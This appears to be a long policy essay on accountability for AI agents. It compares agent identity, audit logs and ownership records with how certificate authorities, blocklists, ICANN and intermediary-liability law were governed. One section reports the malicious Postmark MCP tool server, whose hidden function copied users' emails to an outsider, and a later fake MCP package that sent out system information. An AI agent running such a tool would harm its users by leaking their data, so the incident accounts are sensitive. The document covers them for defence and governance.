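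Once a dispute begins, a company may also want to change the record it wrote. A signature on each request would let D prove what it had received. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) also includes transparency receipts. In one version, a service sends a digital fingerprint of each record to an independent log as soon as it makes the record. Anyone who later compares the record with its fingerprint can detect a change, and the log never has to hold the record itself.

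### The missing record of ownership

Suppose every service kept good records, and the consulting firm brought its complaint 14 months later. The credentials would have expired long before, by design. The logs would still contain the tool server's identifier, but someone would have to find out who owned the server on the day of the purchase and who had since taken over that owner's obligations.

Naveed Ihsanullah asked about this gap at the July session on agent communication. Thomas Hardjono asked in the session's chat whether the proposed framework would include ways to record an agent's owner to designate legal liability, and added that the American Bar Association was interested. The IETF's draft minutes contain no reply to either question.

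No group had clearly taken on the task. The agent communication proposal relied on WIMSE and OAuth for identity, and DAWN's charter excludes identity management. AUDIT would define records of what agents did, but its draft charter doesn't mention lasting ownership. Engineers can't decide who is legally liable, so they understandably left the subject alone. But they could define a standard entry that lists a legal owner and an address for legal notices.

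Hardjono had already helped design part of an answer in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025). The paper extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logins, with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and the third records the user's permission for that agent to act within stated limits. The proposal also translates plain-language instructions into explicit permissions that people can check. With that check, the office manager might have seen "buy tickets, up to $3,000 each" on her screen and stopped the assistant at that point.

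*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes measures for the whole system. One is identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law recognises. Two more are certification, which lets other parties verify claims about how an agent behaves, and agent IDs, which distinguish one running copy of an agent from another.

South and colleagues' proposal is closer to working software, and its tokens would give good evidence of who authorised an action. Identity binding more directly addresses who will answer for that action. But a link to a legal owner stays useful only if someone maintains it, and neither design assigns that job to a particular institution.

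Some people from the domain name world want to build identity systems for agents. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP, joined a project to build a durable identity layer for agents. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, promotes the Agent Name Service, which would use the domain name system to show who operates an agent and whether its owner or software has changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the standard, so he has a reason to promote it. A notice of every change in owner or software would improve on what registries offer now, but someone would still have to check that the owners are who they claim to be, which registrars did badly under WHOIS.

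An adequate ownership record might need only the owner's legal name, company number and address for legal notices, the dates of ownership, and the name of any successor. An independent party would hold a copy in case the registry failed. The record would have to be kept for years after the agent's credentials ended, for as long as someone could still bring a claim.

### Objections from privacy and exclusion

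A lasting link between agents and people would also be useful for surveillance. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and allows for a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. The agent's instructions contain all of this, far more than a visit to an airline's website would reveal. If the same identifier appeared at a hotel and a pharmacy, the companies could combine what they knew about that person.

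The audit records in the travel example make this problem worse, because the most useful evidence is the instruction itself. A should therefore keep the office manager's words and pass on only what the next service needs. D needs to know whether an order is binding, who will pay and which task it belongs to, but not what the sales meeting is about. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend that agents request the least access a task requires and that services avoid exposing a user's identity to others that don't need it.

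Identification could also shut people out. A website might accept signed requests from a few famous AI companies and refuse all others, including those from a student with a home-made agent or a small, little-known firm. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature gives a site no grounds to treat a visitor differently. But they leave the decision to the site, so their view offers newcomers little protection.

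*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way around both problems. An organisation called an anchor checks an agent's operator against published conditions, such as being a registered company or paying $100. It then issues a credential that lets the agent prove it belongs to the approved group without revealing which member it is. A website can limit how many requests each agent makes, but can't single out one operator or link its visits to one another. The Web Bot Auth group took the idea seriously enough to give it 40 minutes on its July agenda, the same as the signature proposal (IETF, 2026).

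The drawback is that sites can't audit an agent's behaviour or put it on a block list. If credentials are cheap, one operator could also obtain several. Even the anchor can't match a visit to a customer, so serving it with a court order wouldn't reveal who was behind a particular request. The trade-off seems worthwhile for agents that read public web pages, but not for agents that spend $100,000.

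### Disclosure only on lawful request

Purchases by agents might be traced the way many countries trace cars. Anyone can write down a number plate, but only the police and others with a recognised reason can obtain the keeper's name. An identity provider for agents could verify each customer and give the agent a different number for each service it deals with, so that D and a hotel couldn't match their records. The provider would release the customer's name only in response to a court order or another legally recognised request.

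Such a provider would hold a list that thieves and governments would want. A request can be lawful in the country that makes it and still expose a journalist or a dissident. The provider should be able to refuse foreign requests that its own courts wouldn't support, and should tell customers about a disclosure unless a court forbids it. It could also publish how many requests it receives and grants. These measures reduce the risk, but people in serious danger from their own government would still be safer with an anonymous credential, where the task allows one.

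The history of domain records suggests further rules. The provider should check names before issuing a number, since false entries made WHOIS unreliable long before the GDPR. It should publish the names of companies and protect those of individuals, a distinction ICANN's emergency rules didn't require registrars to make. It should have to answer requests for a customer's name within days, or within hours if an agent is still doing damage. Applying ICANN's rule for proxy services would give the provider a reason to comply, because it would be liable for the harm if it didn't name its customer in time.

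In the travel example, A could act as the provider for its own customers. D would see A's name and a number on each order, and could sell tickets without learning which firm was buying. In a dispute, D would send A the number and its evidence, and A would either name the consulting firm or deal with the claim.

Small developers are harder to accommodate because someone who publishes a tool server from home is both a private person and a business. Company C could verify the developer's name but publish only a number in its registry. C would then need staff who could tell a real court order for the name from a forged one, and many registries list servers for free, so they have no listing fees to pay for that staff.

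## Enforcing rules without a central authority

Suppose company C names the tool server's developer, and the developer refuses to change the default that led to the 40 tickets. Neither C nor the people who maintain MCP can require the change. But A can disconnect the server from its assistant, C can delist it, and D can reject its orders. If enough of them do so, the developer has to comply or lose the server's users. Browser makers have enforced the rules for website certificates this way since 2011, and they have left a detailed public record.

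### What a certificate vouches for

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a bank, it must check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank rather than an eavesdropper. A certificate authority vouches for the key by issuing a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular web address. Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller (2023) explain in *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet* that the most basic certificates show only that the applicant controls the address. Others also confirm which organisation runs the site, but no certificate shows that the site is honest.

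Each browser relies on a list of accepted authorities, called a root store. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the main ones. An authority on the list can vouch for almost any website, so a careless one endangers sites that never bought anything from it. If an authority isn't on the list, visitors to its customers' sites see a warning, and many leave. Srivastava and colleagues consider these warnings the system's only real penalty.

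The CA/Browser Forum needs two-thirds of the certificate authorities' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes to adopt a rule for certificates (Zacharopoulos, 2024, *Vote Results on Ballot FORUM-022*), and website owners have no vote.

Certificate authorities voted 25 to none, with five abstentions, to shorten the life of certificates, and all four browser makers voted in favour, according to the security researcher Scott Helme. This near-unanimity is less impressive because a browser maker can impose a limit alone. In 2019 the authorities voted down a limit of about 13 months, but Apple imposed it in its own browser a year later. The authorities complied because few customers would buy a certificate that failed on an iPhone.

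### How public logs expose mistakes

An authority could once issue a false certificate without anyone else knowing. Google engineers designed a remedy called Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published in 2013. It works as follows:

1. The authority sends each new certificate to public logs that other organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt, which is a promise to publish the entry.
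3. The authority supplies the receipts with the certificate. Chrome has rejected new certificates without them since 2018.
4. Website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

A log combines the digital fingerprints of all its entries into one. Deleting or altering an old entry would change the combined fingerprint, and observers who had kept earlier copies of it would notice. The logs let outsiders find mistakes without the authority's cooperation, and the dated receipts make it hard for an authority to backdate a certificate. But the logs help only if someone checks them, and they don't prevent a false certificate from working.

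### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for government services, among others. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) investigated its collapse for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. An intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one for Google's sites. Someone used that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and couldn't rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with records on the servers that issued them.

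Browser makers learned of the attack in late August, after an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning in Chrome. Within days, Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) announced DigiNotar's permanent removal. DigiNotar hadn't told Mozilla about the false certificates, nobody knew how many there were, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates for Dutch government services because the government vouched for them, but the government withdrew its assurance after auditing DigiNotar. Officials told citizens to go back to pen and paper, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy in September.

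Symantec was far larger. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer reported 108 improper certificates from its authorities, which he had found in the public logs. Nine lacked the domain owner's permission and 99 lacked proper checks (Kiledjian, 2017, *The start of the end for Symantec cert trust on Google's Chrome*).

Google concluded after an investigation that Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without enough supervision. It estimated that this affected at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated, and said that it had identified 127 bad certificates and that they had harmed no consumers. Much of the difference arose because Google included certificates whose checks it could no longer rely on.

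Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates that were valid in January 2015. Google feared that removing Symantec at once would break many sites and teach people to ignore warnings, so it published a proposal in March 2017 and invited comments. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) sets out the final timetable. Chrome would start rejecting Symantec's oldest certificates in April 2018 and all certificates from its old systems in October 2018.

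Symantec sold the business to DigiCert, another certificate authority. Symantec's customers had to replace their certificates before the deadlines, and those who renewed from the old systems in late 2017 had to replace them again within a year. Many were slow to switch, and in October 2018 Mozilla postponed its own final step because well over 1% of the million most popular websites still used the old certificates.

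Entrust's removal in 2024 followed a series of failings rather than an attack. In *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (2024), Ryan Dickson of Google listed nine kinds of failing, with 36 links to the evidence. They included late incident reports, broken promises and breaches of the Forum's rules, some of them wilful. Entrust had submitted two plans for improvement, but Google found neither convincing.

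Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced on 27 June that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates. The cut-off was eventually set at 12 November. Chrome kept accepting older certificates until they expired, so customers could wait until renewal to change supplier. Chrome dates a certificate by its earliest log receipt, so an authority cannot avoid the cut-off by backdating. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor in early 2025.

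Google has since acted against smaller authorities. On 30 May 2025, it announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary after 31 July. In July 2026, it told the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional that one of its root certificates broke a rule reserving such roots for websites. An authority's other certificates derive from its roots. Firmaprofesional's incident report, on a tracker run by Mozilla (2026), gives a cut-off of 30 September. The company chose to withdraw the root rather than ask for an exemption.

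| Authority | Main evidence | Notice | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | False certificates in use against the public | None | Rejected within days |
| Symantec, 2017–2018 | Missing checks and poor supervision | Almost 9 months to the first cut-off, 15 to the last | Customers had to replace them |
| Entrust, 2024 | Years of breaches and broken promises | 4½ months | Accepted until they expired |
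| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated compliance failures | 2 months | Accepted until they expired |
| Firmaprofesional, 2026 | A root with other uses besides websites | Under 3 months | Accepted until they expired |

These removals succeeded by the test used for the internet bodies. Browser makers carried out their decisions, and each authority either reformed its systems under new owners or stopped issuing certificates that the browsers accepted. But the system has unusual advantages. Four companies control nearly all the lists, a certificate is useless without those lists, and a website can usually buy a replacement the same day.

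### Blocklists and the McColo shutdown

Refusal has worked less well against spam. Email blocklist operators publish the addresses of machines that send spam, and mail servers check each sender against the list before accepting a message. The engineer Paul Vixie started an early list in 1997, and Spamhaus, founded in 1998, runs some of the most widely used lists today.

Mail providers can abandon a blocklist that stops too much legitimate mail, which gives its operator a reason to be careful. But the person whose message is blocked usually didn't choose the list and may not know about it. SPEWS, an influential blocklist in the early 2000s, had anonymous operators and no contact address. It sometimes listed innocent customers of a company that hosted a spammer, in order to pressure the company.

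Suing over a blocklist can take years. The American marketing company e360 Insight won an $11.7 million judgment against the blocklist operator Spamhaus in 2006, after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. Appeals and a new hearing on damages had reduced the award to $3 by 2011.

Networks can also disconnect a whole company. McColo, a hosting company in California, rented machines to gangs that used them to control large numbers of infected computers. Brian Krebs, a reporter at *The Washington Post*, sent evidence to the two main carriers that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off on 11 November 2008. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost immediately.

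No court had ordered McColo's disconnection. A few days later, McColo briefly reconnected through another carrier, which gave one gang time to send its infected computers new instructions. Spam returned to its earlier level within about four months. Unlike a certificate authority, which can't replace Chrome, the gangs could switch to another hosting company.

### ICANN's contracts with registrars

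Registrars need ICANN's accreditation to sell domain names under .com and similar endings. When one breaks its contract, ICANN usually writes to it privately and then publishes a notice of breach. A registrar that doesn't correct the fault within 21 days can lose its accreditation, and ICANN then arranges for another company to take over its customers' names.

ICANN did this to EstDomains, a registrar popular with criminals, in the same month as the McColo shutdown. It moved about 281,000 names to another registrar, so ordinary customers kept their addresses. But ICANN relied on the fraud conviction of EstDomains' president, not on what customers had done with the names, because its contract with registrars included little about customers' conduct. Since April 2024 the contract has required registrars to act promptly when they have good evidence that someone is using a name for phishing,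 malware or certain other abuses.

These penalties are more orderly than a blocklist because the contract states the duties and the enforcement steps in advance. But they affect fraudsters only indirectly. ICANN can punish a registrar that ignores complaints, but a fraudster who loses one domain name can buy another elsewhere within minutes. ICANN also depends on fees from the companies it polices, so critics have reason to doubt that it enforces its rules strictly.

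### Response teams and FIRST

During the Morris worm of 1988, some sites disconnected themselves from the network. This kept the worm out but cut them off from emails explaining how to stop it. An American coordination centre was then set up at Carnegie Mellon University, giving people one place to report problems and get advice. FIRST, the forum that connects incident response teams like this one, has government, commercial and academic members, according to Komaitis.

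A team that discovers a weakness can warn the others, suggest a repair and say how widely they may share the warning, but it can't make anyone install the repair. Warnings work when the recipients want to protect themselves and mainly need information. They do little about a hosting company that profits from attackers.

An organization that cannot give orders can still refuse membership. In March 2022, weeks after ICANN declined to remove Russia's .ru domain, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended its Russian and Belarusian teams. The suspension may have increased other members' trust in FIRST, but the suspended teams received fewer warnings about attacks that could spread from their networks to others.

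### The Postmark server

The security firm Koi found the hidden function in the unofficial Postmark email server when its automated scanner flagged a change in version 1.0.16. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. The 15 harmless versions covered only two days, so users had very little time to test the server before the malicious release.

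Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm, the software catalogue that distributed it. Google's security staff supplied a public warning, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dated 26 September. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and told users to remove it, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords that might have leaked. ThaiCERT, a response team in Thailand, passed on the warning on 1 October.

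Deleting the package stopped new downloads, but the copies already on people's computers kept working, and Koi, npm and MCP's maintainers could not reach those copies. Other companies might have done more. Postmark, whose service the server used to send mail, could have refused to deliver copies of emails to the outside address. The makers of agent applications could have checked installed servers against OSV's warning and declined to start the bad version.

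The extent of the harm is uncertain. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the outsider between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth were in active use. ThaiCERT reports 1,643 downloads, some of which may have been automatic.

The removal didn't deter everyone. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package from June that imitated an official MCP database server and, as soon as it was installed, sent out information about the user's computer.

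### Who could refuse an agent or a tool server

Companies that make both AI models and the applications people use them in are the closest equivalent to browser makers. Anthropic's terms for its directory of tool servers let it test servers' security and remove any that fall below its standards. Removal from a directory is milder than a browser warning, since users may still be able to add the server by hand. A block inside the application would be much harder to get around.

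The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry could act as a blocklist, but its moderation policy is limited. Under that policy, its operators remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work. They leave up servers with security weaknesses and tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The MCP project asks people to report a malicious server first to the catalogue that holds its code. Bucknall and colleagues add that the registry has put off scanning code until a later version.

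When the operators of the official registry remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted. A participant in the online discussion *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers* pointed out that other catalogues would have to check for deletions often. A catalogue that copied the registry once a week could list a malicious server for six days after its removal.

Cloud hosts could cut off service, as McColo's carriers did. They can shut down a server that runs on their machines, but not one that runs on a user's own computer, and the developer can move to another host.

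Payment networks have the most direct influence over anyone who needs to be paid. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and found that three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study. Spammers could replace a web address much more easily than a bank. In the travel example, the developer took no money, so a card network could pressure only D, perhaps by requiring confirmation before an agent buys a non-refundable ticket.

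### The power of a few gatekeepers

Ken Dawber, commenting on Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement, objected that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner". Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. This is a fair answer to DigiNotar but a less fair one to its customers. They had broken no rule, and their visitors all used browsers that were making the same decision.

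The gatekeepers are also less independent of one another than one might expect from their number. In July, Gervase Markham (2017) told Mozilla's security mailing list that Mozilla would accept Google's dates for distrusting Symantec's certificates unless it decided otherwise by the end of the month. Acting earlier would have made Firefox the first browser to break sites that used those certificates. Common dates were simpler for website owners, but they left Google's view largely unchecked.

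Google also sets rules that the Forum hasn't voted on. Ivan Ristić, who writes a newsletter on web security, reports that Google's 2025 policy ended the use of Chrome's accepted roots for purposes other than websites, such as signing software. Under this policy Chrome was due to drop three of DigiCert's roots on 1 July 2026, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026), although nobody had accused DigiCert of misconduct. DigiCert also tells its customers that Google will allow each authority only two active roots for websites from September 2027. Simpler lists are probably safer, but the organisations that must reorganise their certificates had no say in these rules.

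A gatekeeper may also compete with the companies it judges. In 2017, Google was setting up its own certificate authority while removing Symantec. The evidence against Symantec was public and strong, so the timing doesn't show that Google acted for gain. The temptation would be greater with agents, because a model provider could find fault with a tool that competes with its own. Sine (2026), in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, worries that agents will favour businesses that pay for placement or integrate with the provider's platform.

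Payment companies have used this power in a political dispute. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010, after it published American diplomatic cables. No court had ordered them to. An Icelandic court later ruled that Visa's local partner had broken its contract, but by then WikiLeaks had gone without most of its card donations for over a year.

Large firms are harder to exclude. Mozilla removed DigiNotar in days, whereas Symantec's customers had until October 2018. Earlier in 2011, Mozilla had kept Comodo, a much larger authority than DigiNotar, after an intruder obtained false certificates there too. Size isn't the only explanation, since Comodo had contained the problem and reported it immediately. But Google cited Symantec's market share as a reason for acting slowly.

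Excluding company B from the agent ecosystem would be harder still, because A's assistant runs on B's model and would stop working. A website can change its certificate in an afternoon, but A might need months to adapt and test its product with another model. Other companies could threaten a smaller penalty that they would be more likely to carry out, such as refusing unconfirmed purchases from agents on B's model.

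### Notice, evidence, graduated penalties and appeal

The right amount of notice depends on the danger. With DigiNotar, each day of delay would have exposed more people to interception. Entrust's failings were mostly a reason to expect trouble later, so it made sense to keep trusting its existing certificates. That compromise wouldn't work well for tool servers, because they can change overnight. A could safely keep using one during a notice period only by running a fixed copy that someone had inspected.

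Publishing evidence has worked best so far. Ayer's discovery, Google's claims and Symantec's denials were all public, so outsiders could see that the two companies disagreed about 30,000 certificates and why. Entrust could check each of Dickson's links. A gatekeeper that blocks a tool server could similarly publish the server's version, the request it sent to the server and the server's response, with customer data removed. It might have to wait a few days if the details would help attackers.

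Graduated penalties give a company a chance to improve, but they haven't always worked. Helme recalls that after an incident in 2015, Google made Symantec log its certificates before other certificate authorities had to. Symantec still made mistakes and eventually lost browsers' trust, but the logging made those mistakes easier to find.

Partial penalties also get lost when others copy a list. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) studied lists derived from Mozilla's and found that "rigid on-or-off trust" was a basic obstacle. Someone who copies such a list must either keep trusting a suspect authority completely or drop it. Agent registries could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a few common labels, such as "no new users" and "confirm every purchase".

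Appeals are the weakest part of enforcement in these cases. Google took comments on its Symantec plan and told Entrust that it might regain trusted status, but Google would judge the result in both cases. The MCP Registry has people appeal by posting an objection on the project's own page, where the operators who made the decision can read it.

A European Union regulation adopted in 2024 adds outside review when browser makers block some certificates. Browsers must recognise website certificates from authorities that meet the EU's requirements and have government approval. A browser maker can still block a certificate over a security breach, but it has to explain its concerns to regulators in writing. The national supervisor can then investigate and ask it to lift the block. The drawback is that governments can be wrong about an authority's security, as the Dutch government was about DigiNotar.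 The regulation handles this sensibly by letting browser makers block a certificate before the review.

Gatekeepers for agents could follow the same order. If A's scanner found a hidden function in the developer's server, A would block the server immediately and publish its evidence. The developer could then appeal to a reviewer who worked for neither A nor a competing toolmaker and had to answer within a week. If the reviewer found that the scanner was wrong, A would restore the server and send the correction to every registry that had copied the warning.

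## How the law divided responsibility among internet companies

Blocking or restoring a tool server doesn't give the consulting firm back the $100,000 it spent on tickets. The voluntary bodies mostly didn't address compensation. The IETF doesn't compensate anyone for harm done through its protocols. Browser makers removed DigiNotar, but their rules provided no compensation for the people in Iran whose traffic an attacker had intercepted. The CA/Browser Forum came closest to settling who pays, because its rules for the most thoroughly checked certificates forbid certificate authorities to cap their liability below $2,000 per customer or user.

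Legislatures and courts decided the rest. Much of their law concerns intermediaries, companies that carry, host or pass on what others put online. A victim can usually find an intermediary and collect money from it, while the person who caused the harm may be anonymous or penniless. But an intermediary that had to pay for all the harm its users caused would accept far fewer of them. Lawmakers and ICANN adopted four different ways to divide responsibility between 1996 and 2000, and courts changed three of them in 2026.

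### Broad immunity in the United States

Two American court rulings in the 1990s gave online services a reason not to moderate. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter that it hadn't reviewed. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened messages. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A separate clause protects services that remove material in good faith.

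A service keeps this protection even if it knows about the harm. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts but received death threats. He complained to AOL, which in his account was slow to remove the advertisements and let new ones appear. A federal appeals court rejected his claim against AOL in 1997, reasoning that if services were liable once they were notified, they would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about. Nobody ever identified the person who posted the advertisements, so Zeran couldn't sue that person instead.

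Section 230 doesn't affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law or certain sex-trafficking cases. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lists these exceptions in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

Immunity let small organisations publish reviews, encyclopedia entries and forum posts by millions of strangers. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a technology news site, thinks its main benefit was that judges could dismiss weak lawsuits at the start, before legal bills grew. The main drawback is that some victims get no remedy. For example, Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than 1,000 men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick complained to Grindr repeatedly, but the courts held that Section 230 barred most of his lawsuit.

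Narrowing the immunity also has drawbacks. Within days of Congress adding the sex-trafficking exception in 2018, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, though most of those advertisements were presumably lawful.

Plaintiffs now tend to sue over how a service works instead of what its users post. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta and others of designing their apps to be addictive. When a trial judge refused to dismiss some of these claims, Meta tried to appeal immediately. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so Meta would have to wait for a final judgment before appealing.

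Writing for EFF, Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services with less money than Meta will take down users' posts to avoid such lawsuits. The Craigslist episode makes this plausible. But trial judges can still dismiss weak cases early, so the ruling mainly hurts services whose judge wrongly refuses to dismiss a weak case.

Sixteen days after the ruling, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle with 47 states. Its 2025 revenue was $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

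Claims about design still have to show that the design caused the harm. In November, New York's highest court voted 4–3 to dismiss lawsuits over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, in which survivors and victims' relatives accused social media companies of helping to radicalise the gunman, according to Peltz (2026) in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. The court dismissed the claims against some defendants, including Discord and Twitch, under Section 230. For Meta, Google and Reddit, it held that the shooting was not a foreseeable result of how they had designed their platforms. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that the majority limited its foreseeability ruling to a case in which the design had allegedly harmed the gunman and not the plaintiffs. Someone who sues over their own addiction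 could still win in New York.

### Copyright notices and the duty to remove

Because Section 230 leaves out intellectual property, copyright got its own rules in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Under its safe harbour, a company that hosts users' files owes no damages for their copyright infringement if it meets certain conditions. It must not know about the infringement, or profit directly from infringement it could control. It must close the accounts of repeat infringers, and remove material promptly after a valid notice. The procedure is as follows:

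1. The copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the copy.
2. The host removes the copy and tells the user.
3. A user who objects can send a counter-notice with a name and address, and must accept a court's authority to hear the dispute.
4. The host puts the copy back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has sued.

The notice-and-takedown rule let sites such as YouTube accept uploads without checking each one first, and gave copyright owners a quick remedy without a lawsuit. But a host that ignores a valid notice risks damages of up to $150,000 per work, while one that obeys an invalid notice usually loses nothing. Hosts therefore have good reason to remove material without checking whether the notice is valid.

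Jennifer Urban and colleagues measured the result in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), using a random sample from more than 108 million requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine over six months. In 4.2% of the sample, the material plainly wasn't the work the sender named. Another 28.4% raised other doubts, such as a possible fair use. If the sample was representative, the clear mismatches alone would come to about 4.5 million requests.

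Large hosts also run automatic systems that do more than the law requires. YouTube reported 722 million automated copyright claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% but won 60% of those disputes, which led to more than a million corrections. The undisputed claims were probably more accurate on average, and most claims diverted a video's advertising income without removing the video.

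The safe harbour for internet providers that carry data also requires them to cut off repeat infringers. A monitoring company notified the provider Cox of more than 160,000 apparent infringements by its subscribers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but record companies argued that it should have done more. In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion over more than 10,000 works, as Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. An appeals court threw out the award but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

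The Supreme Court reversed that finding on 25 March 2026. It held that contributory infringement requires intent, which a plaintiff can prove only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement (the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026)). Knowing about infringement and doing nothing isn't enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that this makes the safe harbour obsolete. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) notes that the ruling covers social media as well as internet providers.

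Sotomayor's concern is logical, because few companies will work to qualify for protection from a liability they no longer face. But in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep following the procedure as additional protection. Providers can still face other claims, for example if they profit from infringement they have the power to stop.

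### Europe's conditional exemption

A 2000 European Union directive on electronic commerce applied one rule to nearly all illegal material, including defamation and counterfeit goods, and that rule is now in the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to the law firm De Bandt, a host isn't liable for illegal material if it plays a neutral role, doesn't actually know about the material, and removes it promptly after finding out. *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* explains that governments can't require hosts to search everything their users post, a limit meant to discourage censorship. A small host could therefore serve customers across the EU without inspecting their files.

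The DSA added duties that apply whether or not a host is liable for a particular item. Hosts must give reasons when they remove something, and online marketplaces must collect identifying information from their sellers. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The European Commission can fine those platforms up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to EU Law Analysis (2025).

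The Commission has started to use this power:

| Company | Date | Fine | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading "blue checkmarks" and poor transparency |
| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | Inadequate action against unsafe and counterfeit products |

*EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), *The Commission takes the lead* (Loyens & Loeff) and *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) describe the three cases. AliExpress called its fine disproportionate. The two marketplace cases show a weakness in rules based on notice, since a seller can list unsafe toys faster than anyone can report them. The fines go to the EU's budget, so a parent who bought one of those toys has to seek compensation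 separately.

Evidence of excessive removal in Europe is harder to interpret. The Future of Free Speech, an American research group, examined deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden in 2024 and found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of them, depending on the sample, were legal. But platforms and page owners also delete legal comments because they are spam or break house rules, so the study can't show how many would have stayed up under a different law.

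The exemption narrowed in June 2026, in a case about a French rule restricting what Coyote, a driving app, could pass on about roadside police checks. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a host controls users' information if it uses algorithms to decide how and in what order others see it. Such a host may lose the exemption, according to Sousa (2026) in *CJEU*. A month later the court considered YouTube videos that promoted gambling, made by someone with a contract to share advertising revenue with Google. Google had reviewed the channel's main theme and most popular videos before signing the contract, so it couldn't claim to be a passive host, according to the CJEU's *Multimedia platforms* (2026).

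*EU: The end of the hosting defence as we know it*, a law firm's commentary (Church, 2026), concludes that the exemption may be nearly useless to modern platforms, since most rank what users see. Both rulings interpreted the 2000 directive, but Church doubts that the DSA's similar wording would lead to a different result. He adds that a host without the exemption isn't automatically liable, because the claimant still has to show that the host itself broke a law, and those laws vary between countries.

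### Why domain-name arbitration worked

In the 1990s, speculators registered companies' names as web addresses and tried to sell the addresses to those companies. Suing them was slow, and they often lived in another country. In 1999 ICANN adopted the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), on the advice of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Everyone who registers a .com name agrees to arbitration under the policy in their contract with the registrar, so legislators did not have to pass a law.

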